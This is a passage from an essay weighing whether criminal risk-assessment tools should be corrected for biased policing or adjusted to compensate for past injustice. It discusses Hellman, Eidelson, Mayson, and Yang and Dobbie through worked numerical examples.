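Supporters of correction argue that if police arrest one group more often for the same conduct, a tool that accurately predicts arrests will misjudge who is likely to offend. Anyone who thinks that equal risk deserves equal treatment should therefore want the tool changed. Correction responds to what Hellman calls accuracy-affecting injustice.

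### The two groups under unequal policing

The tool in the two-group example was perfectly calibrated. Suppose that a third of group A's rearrests happened only because police patrol its neighbourhoods more heavily, and that these extra arrests fell evenly on high and low scorers. Removing them gives the rearrest rates group A would have had if police had treated it like group B.

| | Group A, as recorded | Group A, policed like group B | Group B |
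|---|---|---|---|
| High scorers rearrested | 300 of 500 (60%) | 200 of 500 (40%) | 120 of 200 (60%) |
| Low scorers rearrested | 100 of 500 (20%) | 67 of 500 (13%) | 160 of 800 (20%) |
| Base rate | 40% | 27% | 28% |
| False positive rate | 33% | 41% | 11% |

Group A's base rate falls to just below group B's. A high score now means a 40 per cent chance of rearrest in group A and 60 per cent in group B, so the tool fails the test that Northpointe chose. It also does worse on ProPublica's test, because the 100 high scorers whom police arrested only because of heavier patrols now count as false positives.

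If the court detains everyone with at least a 50 per cent chance of rearrest, it should detain group B's high scorers and release group A's. Someone who saw only the uncorrected scores would think the court had set a more lenient threshold for group A, when it had applied one threshold to the real risks. Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025) argue more generally, in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, that separate thresholds can bring predictions back into line with probabilities when the data are biased against a group. In such cases, Corbett-Davies and colleagues' argument for a single threshold supports the correction.

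Nearly equal base rates also remove most of the mathematical conflict between calibration and equal error rates. But the designer would have to reclassify the members of group A, since half of them still have high scores. The corrected figures make the two groups comparable, but they still count arrests, so they omit every crime that police would miss in both groups.

### Why leaving race out is not enough

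The tool in this example never used race, so deleting race from the data would change nothing. Yang and Dobbie (2020), in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, reviewed eight tools used in policing, bail, sentencing and parole. All eight left race out and used past crime or criminal history.

Lu and Mungan (2026), in *Contagious Discrimination*, explain why even fair prosecutors and judges might fail to keep police bias out of criminal records. In their model of plea bargaining, police charge members of one group more often, but the prosecutor and the judge do not know anyone's race. A charged defendant can accept the prosecutor's offer or go to trial, where everyone has the same chance of conviction. A conviction brings a sentence and a stigma, for instance with employers, that lasts into a second period, when police may charge the person again.

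A clean record is worth less to someone who expects to lose it soon anyway. Let p be the chance that police charge the person in a given period, q the chance of conviction at trial, z the cost of the sentence, and s the cost of the stigma in each period. A clean record at the start of the second period saves the person (1 − pq) × s, which shrinks as p grows. The longest sentence a defendant will accept in the first period is

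qz − (1 − q)s − (1 − q)(1 − pq)s

The first term is the sentence the defendant can expect on average from a trial. The other two are the chance of escaping the stigma now and the chance of escaping it later, both of which the defendant gives up by pleading guilty.

Suppose q is one half, the sentence after trial is 24 months, and the stigma is as bad as 6 months in prison. A defendant with a 20 per cent chance of a later charge will accept a plea offer of up to 6.3 months, and one with a 60 per cent chance will accept up to 6.9. A prosecutor who offers each defendant the longest sentence they will accept gives the second a longer sentence, even without knowing that person's race. If the prosecutor instead offers everyone 6.6 months, the second defendant pleads guilty, while the first goes to trial and has an even chance of acquittal. The two may then leave court with different criminal records,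 which a risk tool will later count, although they faced the same charge on the same evidence.

This is a theoretical result, and the effect is modest. The gap between the two sentences is q(1 − q) × s times the difference in p, so it cannot exceed a quarter of the stigma cost. Lu and Mungan cite research that controlled for the severity of the crime and criminal history, and found that prosecutors were more likely to offer plea deals that included incarceration to Black and Hispanic defendants than to white ones. This finding fits the model, but the researchers pointed to other possible causes, such as whether a defendant could afford a private lawyer. Unequal policing probably does more damage directly, by producing more charges and therefore more convictions. Still, the model gives a reason to doubt that a conviction is an independent check on the police.

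### Predicting a different event

The simplest correction is to predict an outcome that depends less on police discretion. An officer can decide whether to arrest someone for loitering but has much less choice about a stabbing. A designer who predicts only arrests for violent crimes assumes that police record violence about equally well in every group.

Berk and Elzarka (2019), in *Almost Politically Acceptable Criminal Justice Risk Assessment*, give figures for 300,000 people released after a first court hearing in a large American city. Police rearrested 44 per cent of the Black defendants and 42 per cent of the white ones. For violent crimes alone, the figures were 11 and 7 per cent. Switching from any arrest to violent arrest would have widened the gap between the groups in that city. The wider gap is no objection to the switch as a correction, because the aim is to make forecasts true,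 not equal. But people who support correction in the hope of lower scores for Black defendants may not get them.

Arrest records can also be distorted in the opposite direction, understating violence in disadvantaged neighbourhoods. Berk and Elzarka note that police tend to solve a smaller share of crimes there, even of homicides, partly because witnesses fear for their safety. Violent arrests are also rare enough to be hard to predict. When the researchers trained a tool in the ordinary way, more than three-quarters of its forecasts of violent arrest were wrong for both races.

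Predicting convictions instead of arrests removes the cases in which the police had little evidence, but convictions also depend on everything that affects plea bargaining. Defendants jailed before trial plead guilty more often than similar defendants who are free, according to studies that Lu and Mungan cite. A tool that leads a judge to detain someone could therefore help cause a conviction that its designers would count as a correct prediction.

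Missed court dates depend less on police patrols than arrests do. Yang and Dobbie used them as the main outcome in their work on New York City, where the risk of a missed hearing was the only risk the law let judges consider when setting bail. That outcome suits such bail hearings, but a sentencing judge or a parole board wants to know whether the person will commit another crime.

### Discounting parts of the record

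A designer can also drop or discount suspect inputs such as drug arrests, petty offences and old convictions. This assumes that the designer knows which entries are inflated and that the rest of the record is informative enough without them. Discounting drug arrests makes the score more accurate only if the groups break drug laws at more similar rates than the arrests suggest. Dropping old convictions removes some traces of harsher policing in the past, but also some real evidence of persistent offending.

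Berk and Elzarka kept only earlier adult arrests that were likely to lead to felony charges, discarding juvenile arrests and arrests for less serious crimes for Black and white defendants alike. Their ordinary tool, trained on everyone, then forecast a violent arrest for 12 per cent of each group, and its forecasts were about equally reliable for both. This is encouraging, but they report no version that kept the discarded arrests, so readers cannot tell from their figures whether dropping those arrests produced this result.

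Discounting parts of a criminal record can also push scores the wrong way. In the New York data, each earlier missed court date was associated with a 2.4-point higher chance of missing another. But among people who were otherwise alike, each earlier felony conviction was associated with a chance about one point lower. A designer who discounted felony convictions to help people with long records would therefore have raised their scores slightly.

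### Removing what proxies carry

Yang and Dobbie propose keeping the inputs but removing the part of each that acts as a proxy for race. In their hypothetical example, 40 of 50 Black defendants and 15 of 50 white defendants have a criminal record. A formula that uses only the record estimates a risk of missing court that is 71 percentage points higher for people with a record than for people without one. Among people of the same race, the difference is only 54 points. The other 17 points arise because people with a record are more likely to be Black, and Black defendants in the example miss court more often.

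In general, leaving race out gives the record a weight of b + g × a, where b is the weight the record should have among people of the same race, g is the gap between the races among people with the same record, and a is the strength of the link between having a record and being Black. In the example, that weight is 54.1 + 33.0 × 0.505, or about 70.7.

The remedy is to fit the formula with race included, which lowers the weight on the record to 54, and then score every defendant as if he had the average value for race. Two people with the same record therefore get the same score. In the example, the average predicted risk becomes 64 per cent for Black defendants and 37 per cent for white defendants, compared with 67 and 32 per cent when race is left out of the formula.

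Whether this corrects the record depends on what causes the gap. In the example, 80 per cent of the Black defendants and 20 per cent of the white defendants are recorded as missing court, so the new scores understate the recorded rate for Black defendants and overstate it for white defendants. The new scores may be closer to the truth if clerks or police record the same conduct differently by race, but they are further from it if more of the Black defendants really do miss hearings, perhaps because they cannot get time off work. The method makes the same adjustment in both cases. Yang and Dobbie defend it as a way to make predictions race-neutral, but they concede that it does not fix mismeasured criminal records or a mismeasured outcome.

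They tested the method on 264,379 cases of Black and white men released before trial in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Every input they examined was correlated with race. They then simulated which defendants a court would release if it chose those with the lowest predicted risk of missing a hearing. Black men made up 76 per cent of the whole sample, and the table gives their share of those released:

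| Share of all defendants released | Race used | Race left out | Proxies removed | Trained on white men only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 63.6% | 69.5% | 70.4% | 70.3% |
| 70% | 69.0% | 71.8% | 72.2% | 71.8% |
| 90% | 73.8% | 74.3% | 74.3% | 74.5% |

Leaving race out made most of the difference, and removing the proxies added less than one percentage point. If courts had released half of all defendants, removing the proxies would still have freed an estimated 3,500 more Black defendants over the five years. That gain is worthwhile if it makes the scores more accurate, but it is smaller than one would expect from the common claim that proxies restore almost all of the effect of race. The weights barely changed because, after accounting for the other facts, being Black added only 3.5 percentage points to the predicted chance of a missed hearing.

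*Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2024) presents a later method with a stronger claim to accuracy. The method looks for inputs that differ between groups among people who would have behaved the same way, and removes those differences. This requires estimating what detained defendants would have done if released, which the paper does by comparing bail judges, whom New York assigns almost at random. The resulting tools removed the disparity and made more accurate predictions. Comparing judges can fill the gap that detention leaves in the data, but it cannot reveal crimes that police never recorded or arrests they should not have made.

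### Learning from white defendants only

The last column of the table shows the results of a different method. If police records are more trustworthy for white people, a designer can use data from white defendants alone to learn how strongly each fact is associated with the outcome, then apply the same formula to everyone. This keeps biased policing of Black defendants out of both the weights and the outcome used to set them. When Yang and Dobbie predicted rearrest instead of missed hearings, the method freed an estimated 7,600 more Black defendants at the 50 per cent release rate, compared with 3,300 for removing proxies.

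The weakness of training a formula only on white defendants is that it still scores a Black defendant on his own record. Suppose that heavier policing has given him four convictions, where a white man who behaved the same way would have two. The formula gives all four full weight. An ordinary tool, trained partly on Black defendants with inflated records, might have learned to give each conviction less weight. Training on white defendants alone rules out that adjustment, while Purves and Davis's separate tracks would make it deliberately.

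Something like this may have happened to Berk and Elzarka, who trained a tool on the white defendants in their city and then used it for both races. They then tried two adjustments. The table shows the share of each group that each version forecast would be arrested for a violent crime. The records show such arrests for about 7 per cent of white defendants and 11 per cent of Black defendants.

| Version of the tool | White | Black |
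|---|---|---|
| Trained on everyone | 12% | 12% |
| Trained on white defendants | 9% | 16% |
| The same, with the square root of Black defendants' prior arrests | 9% | 21% |
| Trained on white defendants, with violent rearrests given less weight | 3% | 5% |

Training the tool on white defendants created a gap that the ordinary tool did not have. Critics of the police sometimes say that Black defendants' arrest counts are twice what they should be, so the researchers halved them. This changed almost nothing, as they had expected, because the forecast depends mostly on a person's first few arrests. Taking square roots of the counts made the gap worse. The researchers suspect that the tool performed badly because it was trained on ordinary counts and then applied to transformed ones. A designer who thinks the counts are inflated therefore cannot expect a more accurate forecast from simply shrinking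 them after training.

With less weight on violent rearrests, the tool nearly stopped forecasting violence. Among people whom police later arrested for a violent crime, it missed more than 90 per cent of each race, up from 77 per cent of white people and 72 per cent of Black people. The gap between the groups shrank in percentage points, which makes the change look successful, but by the paper's own counts Black defendants went from about 1.6 times as likely as white defendants to get a violent forecast to twice as likely.

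Berk and Elzarka say openly that they wanted a tool critics could accept whether or not the charges of bias were true, which is a different goal from correction. They also point out that pursuing this goal might harm Black residents. In 2018, 92 per cent of the city's homicide victims were Black, and a tool that discounts violent arrests discounts the harm to people like them.

### When nobody knows the size of the distortion

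The most direct correction would be to change the records. Wu and colleagues describe two ways to do this. A designer can change some of the recorded outcomes before training, which computer scientists call "massaging" the data, or give some cases more weight than others. In the two-group example, the designer would relabel 133 of group A's 400 rearrests as if they had not happened. In a real county, nobody would know which rearrests to relabel, or whether the right number was 133, 40 or 200.

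Correcting the records by the wrong amount creates a new error. Suppose the designer removes a third of group A's rearrests, but heavier policing accounts for only a tenth of them. The high scorers in group A then have a real risk of 54 per cent on the comparable measure, but the corrected tool estimates it at 40 per cent. A court with a threshold of 50 per cent would release all 500 of them when, by its own standard, it should detain them. Because most violent crime happens between people of the same race, many of their victims would belong to the group that the correction was meant to help.

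Leaving the tool uncorrected has the same problem, because it amounts to estimating the share at zero. If the true share is a third, the court detains 500 people based on a false figure. Mayson's warning that we do not know the real rates of offending is therefore a reason to be less confident in both the corrected and uncorrected tools, not a reason to prefer the uncorrected one.

A court may not need an exact figure, though. In this example, group A's high scorers fall below the threshold if heavier policing accounts for more than a sixth of their rearrests. Researchers could therefore settle the decision by showing that the share lay between a quarter and a half, but not by showing only that it lay between a tenth and a third, since that range includes a sixth. Designers could publish this kind of tipping point with a tool to show judges and defence lawyers how much of a score depends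 on a disputed assumption.

A correction that is right on average can be wrong for individuals. In the example, the extra arrests were spread evenly, but officers may concentrate on people they already know. If all 133 extra arrests had fallen on high scorers, those people's comparable risk would be 33 per cent instead of 40, and the low scorers would need no correction. A discount by race would also help a Black man from a lightly policed suburb but not a white man from a heavily policed block. Since the argument for correction rests on how police treated a person, a discount tied to the police district and the type of offence would fit it better. That discount would require local evidence on how often people offend and how often police catch them.

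## The case for compensating even when scores are accurate

Suppose the county gathers that local evidence and finds nothing to correct. Police catch offenders equally often in both groups, and group A's base rate really is 40 per cent, compared with 28 per cent in group B, because group A's members had worse schools and fewer jobs. Supporters of correction would leave the tool alone, but supporters of compensation would still change it, arguing that a court may owe something to a defendant whose risk is high because other people wronged him.

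They disagree about why. Hellman thinks the court can wrong the defendant himself, whereas the legal philosopher Benjamin Eidelson is more concerned about the damage such decisions do to society.

### Hellman's principle against compounding injustice

Hellman's main example concerns life insurance. Amy's partner has abused her, so she is more likely than other women to die in the coming year. Leaving him would not make her safe, because women who leave face an especially high risk. An insurer that sets prices by risk will charge Amy more, and its forecast will be correct. Hellman argues that the insurer still has a moral reason not to charge her more.

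On her account, someone compounds an injustice by making its harm worse while taking the injustice, or its direct effects, as the reason for acting. The insurer adds a financial loss to Amy's injuries, and does so because of the abuse. A bystander who fails to help Amy may also do wrong, but does not compound the injustice.

Few decisions are based directly on an injustice, so the argument depends heavily on including decisions based on an injustice's effects. Hellman imagines a job applicant, Aliyah, who lacks the skills employers want because her school was underfunded. The employer who rejects her cares only about the skills, not about why she lacks them. Hellman still thinks the rejection compounds the injustice, because the employer chooses its own criteria and knows that some applicants lack skills because of injustice. Similarly, a judge who detains an unemployed 19-year-old partly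 because he has no job makes him worse off because of something his poor school helped to cause.

Replacing one input with another may not solve the problem. In another of Hellman's examples, employers have discriminated against Darnell, a Black man who now wants a mortgage. The lender knows that judging applicants by salary hurts Black borrowers, so it uses credit history, health and marital status instead. But discrimination may have hurt Darnell on all three. Hellman concludes that designers must deliberately search for predictors less affected by the injustice, because optimizing software only for accuracy does not favor such predictors.

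The principle gives a reason against a decision, but other reasons can outweigh it. A woman may leave a violent partner even if he is violent because someone once abused him, though his history is a reason to consider giving him time to get help. In Amy's case, Hellman thinks the principle should prevail. The insurer could charge Amy the average price and spread the cost over all its customers. An insurer that did this alone would lose business to its rivals, so a law may have to bind them all. Hellman accepts that in hiring and lending, the principle may help only people who narrowly miss the standard. If the same is true in court, the principle would help defendants just above the threshold and leave most detention decisions unchanged.

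Courts also cannot spread risk as insurers can. Amy's extra cost adds a few cents to everyone's premium, but when a released defendant attacks someone, the victim suffers nearly all the harm. The principle is therefore more likely to prevail when the danger is a missed hearing than when it is an assault.

A judge will rarely know whether injustice caused a particular defendant's unemployment. Hellman replies that people have to act on the best evidence they have, and that the more likely a decision is to compound an injustice, the stronger the reason against it. She accepts that lawmakers may want more certainty than an individual needs.

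Hellman uses a parole case to ask whether the cause of a person's higher risk has to be an injustice. Brett grew up in a family where crime was common, and his father and older brother are in prison. He committed a crime at 18, and a parole board is now deciding whether to release him. In the data, people from such families are more likely to reoffend. Perhaps nobody wronged Brett, in which case his upbringing is what Hellman calls a misfortune, a harm that does not come from a wrong. Yet many people will feel that the board should not hold it against him. Hellman accepts that there may be a reason not to compound misfortune too, but she defends only the claim about injustice, of which she is more confident.

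The principle would become much broader if it covered misfortune as well as injustice. Nobody chooses to have an impulsive temperament or to be 19, and both can raise a person's risk. If the board must discount everything a prisoner could not help, little of the forecast may remain. If it discounts only injustice, it must find out why Brett's father went to prison, because unjust policing would make the case one of injustice rather than misfortune.

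### Eidelson's case against racial patterns

In *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, Eidelson (2021) defends compensation without relying on anyone's past. He argues that inequality does extra damage when it follows a visible trait such as race. Employers start to treat race as a sign of skill, so Black workers have less reason to acquire skills that employers will not recognise, which makes the stereotype self-fulfilling. Because Americans live and make friends largely within racial groups, one person's bad luck also limits the chances of the people around them. And when a group carries a stigma, the public responds to its troubles with blame instead of help. Eidelson contrasts the response to crack cocaine in Black communities with the response to opioids in white ones.

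Accurate selection tends to preserve such a pattern, because people who have had fewer chances will, on average, have worse prospects. This would be true even if the decision-maker's predictions were always correct. Eidelson's objection would be just as strong if the pattern had arisen innocently, because it concerns only the pattern's effects.

The two views lead to different verdicts in several of the cases Eidelson discusses:

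| Decision | Hellman's principle | Eidelson's concern about patterns |
|---|---|---|
| A parole board relies on a personality test, and childhood abuse caused the prisoner's bad result | A reason against, because the board uses an effect of the abuse | No objection unless such refusals follow race or a similar trait |
| A prison sets a minimum height for guards, which excludes more women than men | No objection, because injustice did not make women shorter | A reason against |
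| An employer rejects a wealthy recent African immigrant because of a generalisation about Black candidates | No objection if she has suffered little racial injustice | A reason against |
| A bank refuses loans to many Black applicants, most of whom would have defaulted and ended up poorer | A reason against refusing those who would have repaid | No objection if the extra defaults would deepen racial inequality |

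The loan example is the most important for courts. On Eidelson's view, compensation is justified only if it reduces the harmful pattern. Detention can cost people jobs and homes, so releasing more Black defendants could weaken the pattern. But if some of them commit crimes in neighbourhoods that are already poor, their release could strengthen it. Without measurements of both effects, courts cannot tell whether his argument supports a lenient threshold. Hellman's principle gives the defendant a claim of his own that does not depend on how his release affects the group.

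### Does the cause of a person's disadvantage matter?

Eidelson thinks other concerns explain the appeal of Hellman's examples. One is that we should avoid making badly off people worse off, whatever caused their troubles. Another is that an insurer that profits from domestic violence seems to treat it as acceptable. Apart from these concerns, he doesn't think relying on a fact is wrong merely because an injustice caused it.

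Eidelson's version of the parole case is meant to show this. The personality test measures a tendency to violence that would matter just as much in a world without child abuse. The board has no interest in the abuse and gains nothing from it. He concludes that the board owes this prisoner what it owes anyone else who is as badly off, as responsible for his situation and as dangerous.

In *Using (Un)Fair Algorithms in an Unjust World*, Lippert-Rasmussen makes the related criticism that some of the appeal of Hellman's duty actually comes from a separate "proportionality duty". When people compound an injustice without showing any disrespect, he thinks the proportionality duty fully explains whatever is wrong with their conduct. Eidelson cites an unpublished manuscript in which Lippert-Rasmussen draws a similar contrast between Hellman's duty and a duty not to cause further harm to people who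 are already unjustly worse off.

Suppose two prisoners suffered the same abuse as children, and both now have a 60 per cent chance of committing a violent crime. The abuse caused one man's violent tendency, while a head injury from an ordinary accident caused the other's. Refusing parole would harm both men equally. On Hellman's view, the parole board has an additional reason to release the man whose violent tendency came from the abuse. If all that matters is how unjustly badly off each man already is, the board has the same reason to release either man. Anyone who thinks the board should treat the two men alike has little need for a separate principle about compounding injustice.

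Hellman replied to Eidelson that compounding is wrong in itself, whatever attitude it expresses, and that their intuitions may differ. That does not settle the dispute, but a stronger reply is available in criminal sentencing than in insurance. The state that jails a defendant often also ran the school that failed him. Jailing him then adds to a harm for which the state was already responsible, which gives him a complaint that the victim of an accident does not have. This argument supports a narrower principle about states and the people they have wronged, so it does not show that an insurer with no part in Amy's abuse owes her a lower price.

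Lippert-Rasmussen also argues that decisions made with risk tools rarely violate some versions of the anti-compounding duty. One such version, for instance, would cover only decisions made because of the injustice itself, and a tool that counts unemployment does not record what caused the unemployment. The broader version, which covers decisions based on the effects of injustice, risks covering too much, because nearly everything in a disadvantaged person's file may be such an effect to some degree.

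### Would the evidence still work in a just society?

In *Evidence Without Injustice*, Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti (2025) propose a way to separate these cases. They compare two systems for deciding where to send police. One uses records of past crime to forecast where crime will happen. The other uses cameras spread evenly across the city and sends officers when somebody reports a violent crime. Both send more police to minority neighbourhoods and expose innocent residents there to mistaken stops.

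The two systems seem equally objectionable under Hellman's principle, because injustice contributed to the crimes that the cameras record. Loi and colleagues think the forecasts are more troubling. In their view, past crime helps to predict where future crime will happen largely because segregation and neglect have concentrated it in certain places, whereas camera footage would show who committed a crime in any society.

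To apply their test, an evaluator identifies the mechanism that connects the evidence to the outcome and asks whether that mechanism is part of a structural injustice, such as segregation. If it is, the evaluator imagines a similar world without the injustice and asks whether the evidence would still predict the outcome. If not, the evidence fails the test. Courts may still use it, but they should be more cautious about using it to punish or restrain people. The authors think that failing the test also strengthens the case for using the same evidence to help those people.

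A trait caused by injustice can still pass if it would predict the same outcome in a just society. Suppose a medicine works less well in people with diabetes, and poverty has given some patients diabetes. The disease would still weaken the medicine in a just society, so a hospital could consider it when rationing the medicine. Low income would fail if it predicted poor results only because patients could not get to their appointments, and the hospital should pay for their transport. Eidelson's personality test would pass, because a violent personality would remain dangerous in a just society.

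Loi and colleagues expect COMPAS and the PSA to fail, because both rely on facts such as prior arrests, address and employment. But the PSA does not use address or employment, and it counts convictions instead of arrests. It also uses age, which might well predict crime in a just society. The PSA's result therefore depends mostly on criminal history. Loi and colleagues think that without injustice, past convictions might no longer predict future crime, while Eidelson thinks they surely still would. Neither offers the data from a just society that would settle the question.

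In a just society, the link between a criminal record and reoffending would more plausibly weaken than disappear, because some people's habits and temperaments would lead them to keep offending even with good schools and jobs. But the test gives only a pass or a fail. If a record that now indicates a 60 per cent risk would indicate 45 per cent in a just society, a court could not use the test to work out how much to discount it.

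Evidence that does not rest on injustice may predict poorly. Loi and colleagues suggest a tool based on the seriousness of the current offence, credible threats, and any statement that the defendant intends to flee. Northpointe left the current offence out of its violence scale because including it did not improve the forecast. A court might have to choose between a forecast that rests on injustice and one that is hardly better than guessing.

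### Changing the inputs or the score

Removing the inputs that reflect past injustice is the most obvious way to avoid compounding it, but this can harm some defendants without helping any. Suppose 50 defendants have no job and a 60 per cent chance of rearrest, while 50 otherwise similar defendants have jobs and a 40 per cent chance. A court that jails everyone at 50 per cent or above will jail the unemployed and release the rest. If the designer removes employment from the tool, all 100 score 50 per cent, and the court jails the 50 with jobs as well.

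A better method is to keep employment in the formula but score everyone as if they had a job. Every defendant in the example then scores 40 per cent, and the court releases them all. Police later rearrest 30 of the 50 unemployed people, as the accurate tool predicted. This method disregards the extra risk that comes from unemployment but leaves the rest of the score in place, so it fits Hellman's principle more closely than deleting employment does. It also lets the court see how much extra risk it accepts.

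Humerick (2020), in *Reprogramming Fairness*, proposes that risk tools use race directly, modeled on affirmative action in university admissions. Universities considered race because grades and test scores did not reflect how racism had disadvantaged an applicant. Humerick argues that risk tools likewise fail to account for how racism has disadvantaged a defendant. A tool could treat a defendant's race as a "plus factor" that lowers the score, and give less weight to fixed facts that correlate strongly with race but have nothing to do with the person's criminal activity. Designers would reduce the adjustment as racial bias in the system declined. Humerick acknowledges that the proposal faced serious legal obstacles and was not practicable at the time.

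The essay also discusses a milder change that does not mention race, in which judges would give low scores more weight than high ones. The council of the American Law Institute had suggested this because low scores are more often right. In the two-group example, 80 per cent of low scorers avoid rearrest, while 60 per cent of high scorers are rearrested. The same rule would apply to everyone, but relying less on high scores would help group A more because it has more high scorers.

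Humerick argues for equal error rates by citing the maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. The maxim fits sentencing awkwardly, since the defendant is already guilty of one crime and cannot yet be guilty of a future one. Even if we accept the comparison, it does not justify treating the groups differently. In each group, three high scorers will be rearrested for every two who will not, so a court that followed the maxim should release all high scorers in both groups.

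### Changing the threshold

Mayson objects in principle to adjusting scores by race. Suppose a tool labels white defendants high risk at a 15 per cent chance of rearrest and Black defendants only at 25 per cent. It would then label a man with a 20 per cent chance high risk if he is white but not if he is Black. Mayson argues that such a tool no longer assesses risk, because it rates people who pose the same risk differently. She calls this "race-specific risk sorting". She also shares the objection that equal error rates depend on outcomes nobody yet knows.

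The argument is strong against a hidden adjustment, such as Humerick's plus factor, because a judge who reads "20 per cent" should be able to believe it. The argument is weaker against a court that reports the accurate figure and then openly applies different thresholds for detention. Mayson herself says that if the data are sound, the place to redress racial disparity is in the response to risk, not in its measurement. Eidelson cites economists who similarly conclude that officials who care about the racial make-up of the people they select should keep the best available forecast and change how they use it.

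Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, also separates the two questions. He holds that a procedure is non-discriminatory if its predictions are equally reliable for each group, and he treats other demands as matters of distributive justice. On this view, supporters of a lenient threshold for an accurate tool would have to defend it as a fair way to distribute liberty and danger, not as a cure for discrimination.

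Davis, Williams and Yang openly defend redistribution in *Algorithmic Reparation* (2021). They reject the search for fair algorithms because it assumes that people already compete on equal terms. They want designers to direct benefits to groups that society has denied them, taking account of how race, class and gender combine. In criminal justice, this could mean higher risk thresholds for Black defendants and adjustments for heavy policing of poor communities of colour. Their stated aim is to build algorithms that "keep Black men out of prison", and they would abandon a tool that cannot serve such ends. Davis and Williams develop the idea at book length in *The Injustice of Fairness* (2026).

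Reparation normally requires an identifiable wrongdoer, a victim, and a link between the wrong and the loss. Davis and her co-authors drop that requirement, because racial disadvantage works through many institutions at once. They also argue that the harms of conviction and prison compound for Black defendants, spread to their families and communities, and reinforce racial gaps in wealth and health. If so, mistakenly detaining a Black defendant may do more damage than mistakenly detaining a white one, which would support different thresholds even for someone who cares only about consequences.

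*Algorithmic Reparation* is less convincing on COMPAS. It reports that Black defendants reoffended less often than the tool predicted and white defendants more often. ProPublica's figures show unequal error rates, which don't establish that claim, and among defendants with higher-risk scores, police rearrested a slightly larger share of Black defendants than of white defendants. The proposal also combines a correction for heavy policing with compensation. Evidence of biased arrests can justify the correction but not the compensation.

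### What a lenient threshold would cost

The two-group example shows how large the drawbacks of compensation might be. If the court applies one standard to both groups, it detains every high scorer. To bring group A's false positive rate down to group B's 11.1 per cent, it can detain only about 167 of group A's 500 high scorers. In this table, the court is assumed to choose them at random, since the tool gives them all the same score.

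| | Group A, one standard | Group A, false positive rate matched to B | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detained | 500 | 167 | 200 |
| Detained but would not have been rearrested | 200 | 67 | 80 |
| Released and later rearrested | 100 | 300 | 160 |
| False positive rate | 33% | 11% | 11% |
| False negative rate | 25% | 75% | 57% |

The court releases 333 more people. About 133 of them will not be rearrested, so detaining them would have prevented nothing. The other 200 will be rearrested, which is three rearrests for every two people spared needless detention. The gap in false negative rates has also reversed, and the tool now misses a larger share of rearrests in group A than in group B.

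A more detailed score would reduce the number of additional rearrests. Suppose that half of group A's high scorers have a 70 per cent risk and half have a 50 per cent risk. The court could release all the less risky people and detain 222 of the others. It would still spare 133 people from needless detention, and additional rearrests would fall from 200 to about 144. Anyone who wants a lenient threshold therefore has good reason to want an accurate tool. A lenient threshold would still lead to more crime, however. Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated that equalising false positive rates in Broward County would lead released defendants to commit 7 per cent more violent crime.

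Equal error rates are also a poor measure of what society owes group A. The court could equalise the false positive rates by detaining 200 of group B's low scorers, 160 of whom would not have been rearrested. Group B's rate would rise to 33 per cent, matching group A's, but nobody in group A would benefit. There is also no reason why the compensation owed to group A should be exactly enough to equalise the two rates. If group A had suffered the same injustice without its members becoming riskier, the error rates might already be equal, and the group would receive nothing under the rule.

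### Who pays and who benefits

Mayson's practical objection is that the change may harm members of the group it is meant to help. She illustrates this with figures from a study of juveniles by the criminologist Richard Berk. Police rearrested 140 of every 1,000 Black juveniles for a violent crime, and 40 of every 1,000 white juveniles. She then supposes that a tool, for both races, wrongly flags 10 per cent of those who will not be rearrested and misses 80 per cent of those who will.

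| Per 1,000 juveniles | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly flagged | 86 | 96 |
| Rearrests missed | 112 | 32 |
| All errors | 198 | 128 |

Equal error rates produce more total errors among Black juveniles, and if most violence happens within racial groups, Black communities suffer most of the crimes the tool fails to predict. The tool also correctly predicts more future violence among Black juveniles, 28 cases against 8, but Mayson argues that the additional errors outweigh this benefit.

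Mayson's comparison shows that equal rates can produce unequal burdens. It does not show that Black communities would be worse off than under a single standard, because she compares them with white communities rather than with their own position before the change. She also gives equal weight to a missed violent crime and a wrongly flagged child, so someone who thinks one is much worse than the other will get a different total.

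In the two-group example, compensation raises the number of errors affecting group A's members from 300 to 367, because each additional person the court releases is more likely than not to be rearrested. The group still benefits overall if a needless detention is more than one and a half times as bad as a rearrest.

Many rearrests are for offenses that do little harm. In the city that Berk and Elzarka studied, about a quarter of rearrested Black defendants were rearrested for violence. At that ratio, the 200 additional rearrests would include about 50 for violent crimes, and most of the victims would probably come from group A. Some people would accept this to spare 133 others from jail. Far fewer would accept it if the tool predicted only violence and all 200 rearrests were for violent crimes. The case for a lenient threshold is therefore strongest when a tool predicts arrests of any kind.

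Hellman and Eidelson would count these victims differently. The court does not release a defendant because of anything that happened to his future victim, so on Hellman's view it does not compound an injustice against her, but her injury is still a reason that could outweigh his claim. For Eidelson, harm to her and her neighbours counts directly against the policy, because it adds to the inequality the policy is supposed to reduce. If the duty is to avoid further harm to people who are already unjustly badly off, she may have as strong a claim as the defendant.

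The benefits are also badly matched to the wrongs. All 333 people who gain are high scorers in group A. The group's 500 low scorers gain nothing, and neither do neighbours who went to the same schools but were never arrested. A wealthy newcomer to group A could benefit, while a poor member of group B who went to one of those schools could not. Eidelson can accept this mismatch, because he wants to change the pattern and does not claim to pay each person what society owes them. He cites the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's point that cash payments to every member of a disadvantaged group would come closer to rough compensation than affirmative action does.

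The mismatch is harder to excuse under Hellman's principle, which concerns injustice to the particular defendant. A discount based on what happened to that defendant would fit the principle better than a threshold based on race. For example, scoring unemployed defendants as if they had jobs would help the poor member of group B and not the wealthy newcomer. But it would also help a man who lost his job through his own misconduct, unless someone in court asked why he was unemployed.

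## The case for weighing injustice in each person's sentence

Supporters of individual mitigation think the sentencing hearing is the right place to consider past injustice, because someone in court can ask why a defendant is unemployed. They think a sentence should depend on what the person deserves, and that injustice can reduce it by making the person less to blame for the crime. The strictest version of this view gives risk forecasts no role in the length of a sentence, so courts would have no need to adjust any group's scores.

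On this view, the judge shortens the sentence because the man is less blameworthy than someone who committed the same crime with better chances in life, not because society owes him compensation. The view covers fewer decisions than its rivals do, because it applies to sentencing but not to bail or parole.

### One childhood, two effects

Suppose a 22-year-old man has burgled a house. His father beat him, his mother died when he was nine, and he has lived on public assistance and moved often. A judge considering what the man deserves may see grounds for leniency, since he had little help in learning self-control and less chance of honest work than most people his age. A risk tool may use the same facts to predict that he will offend again.

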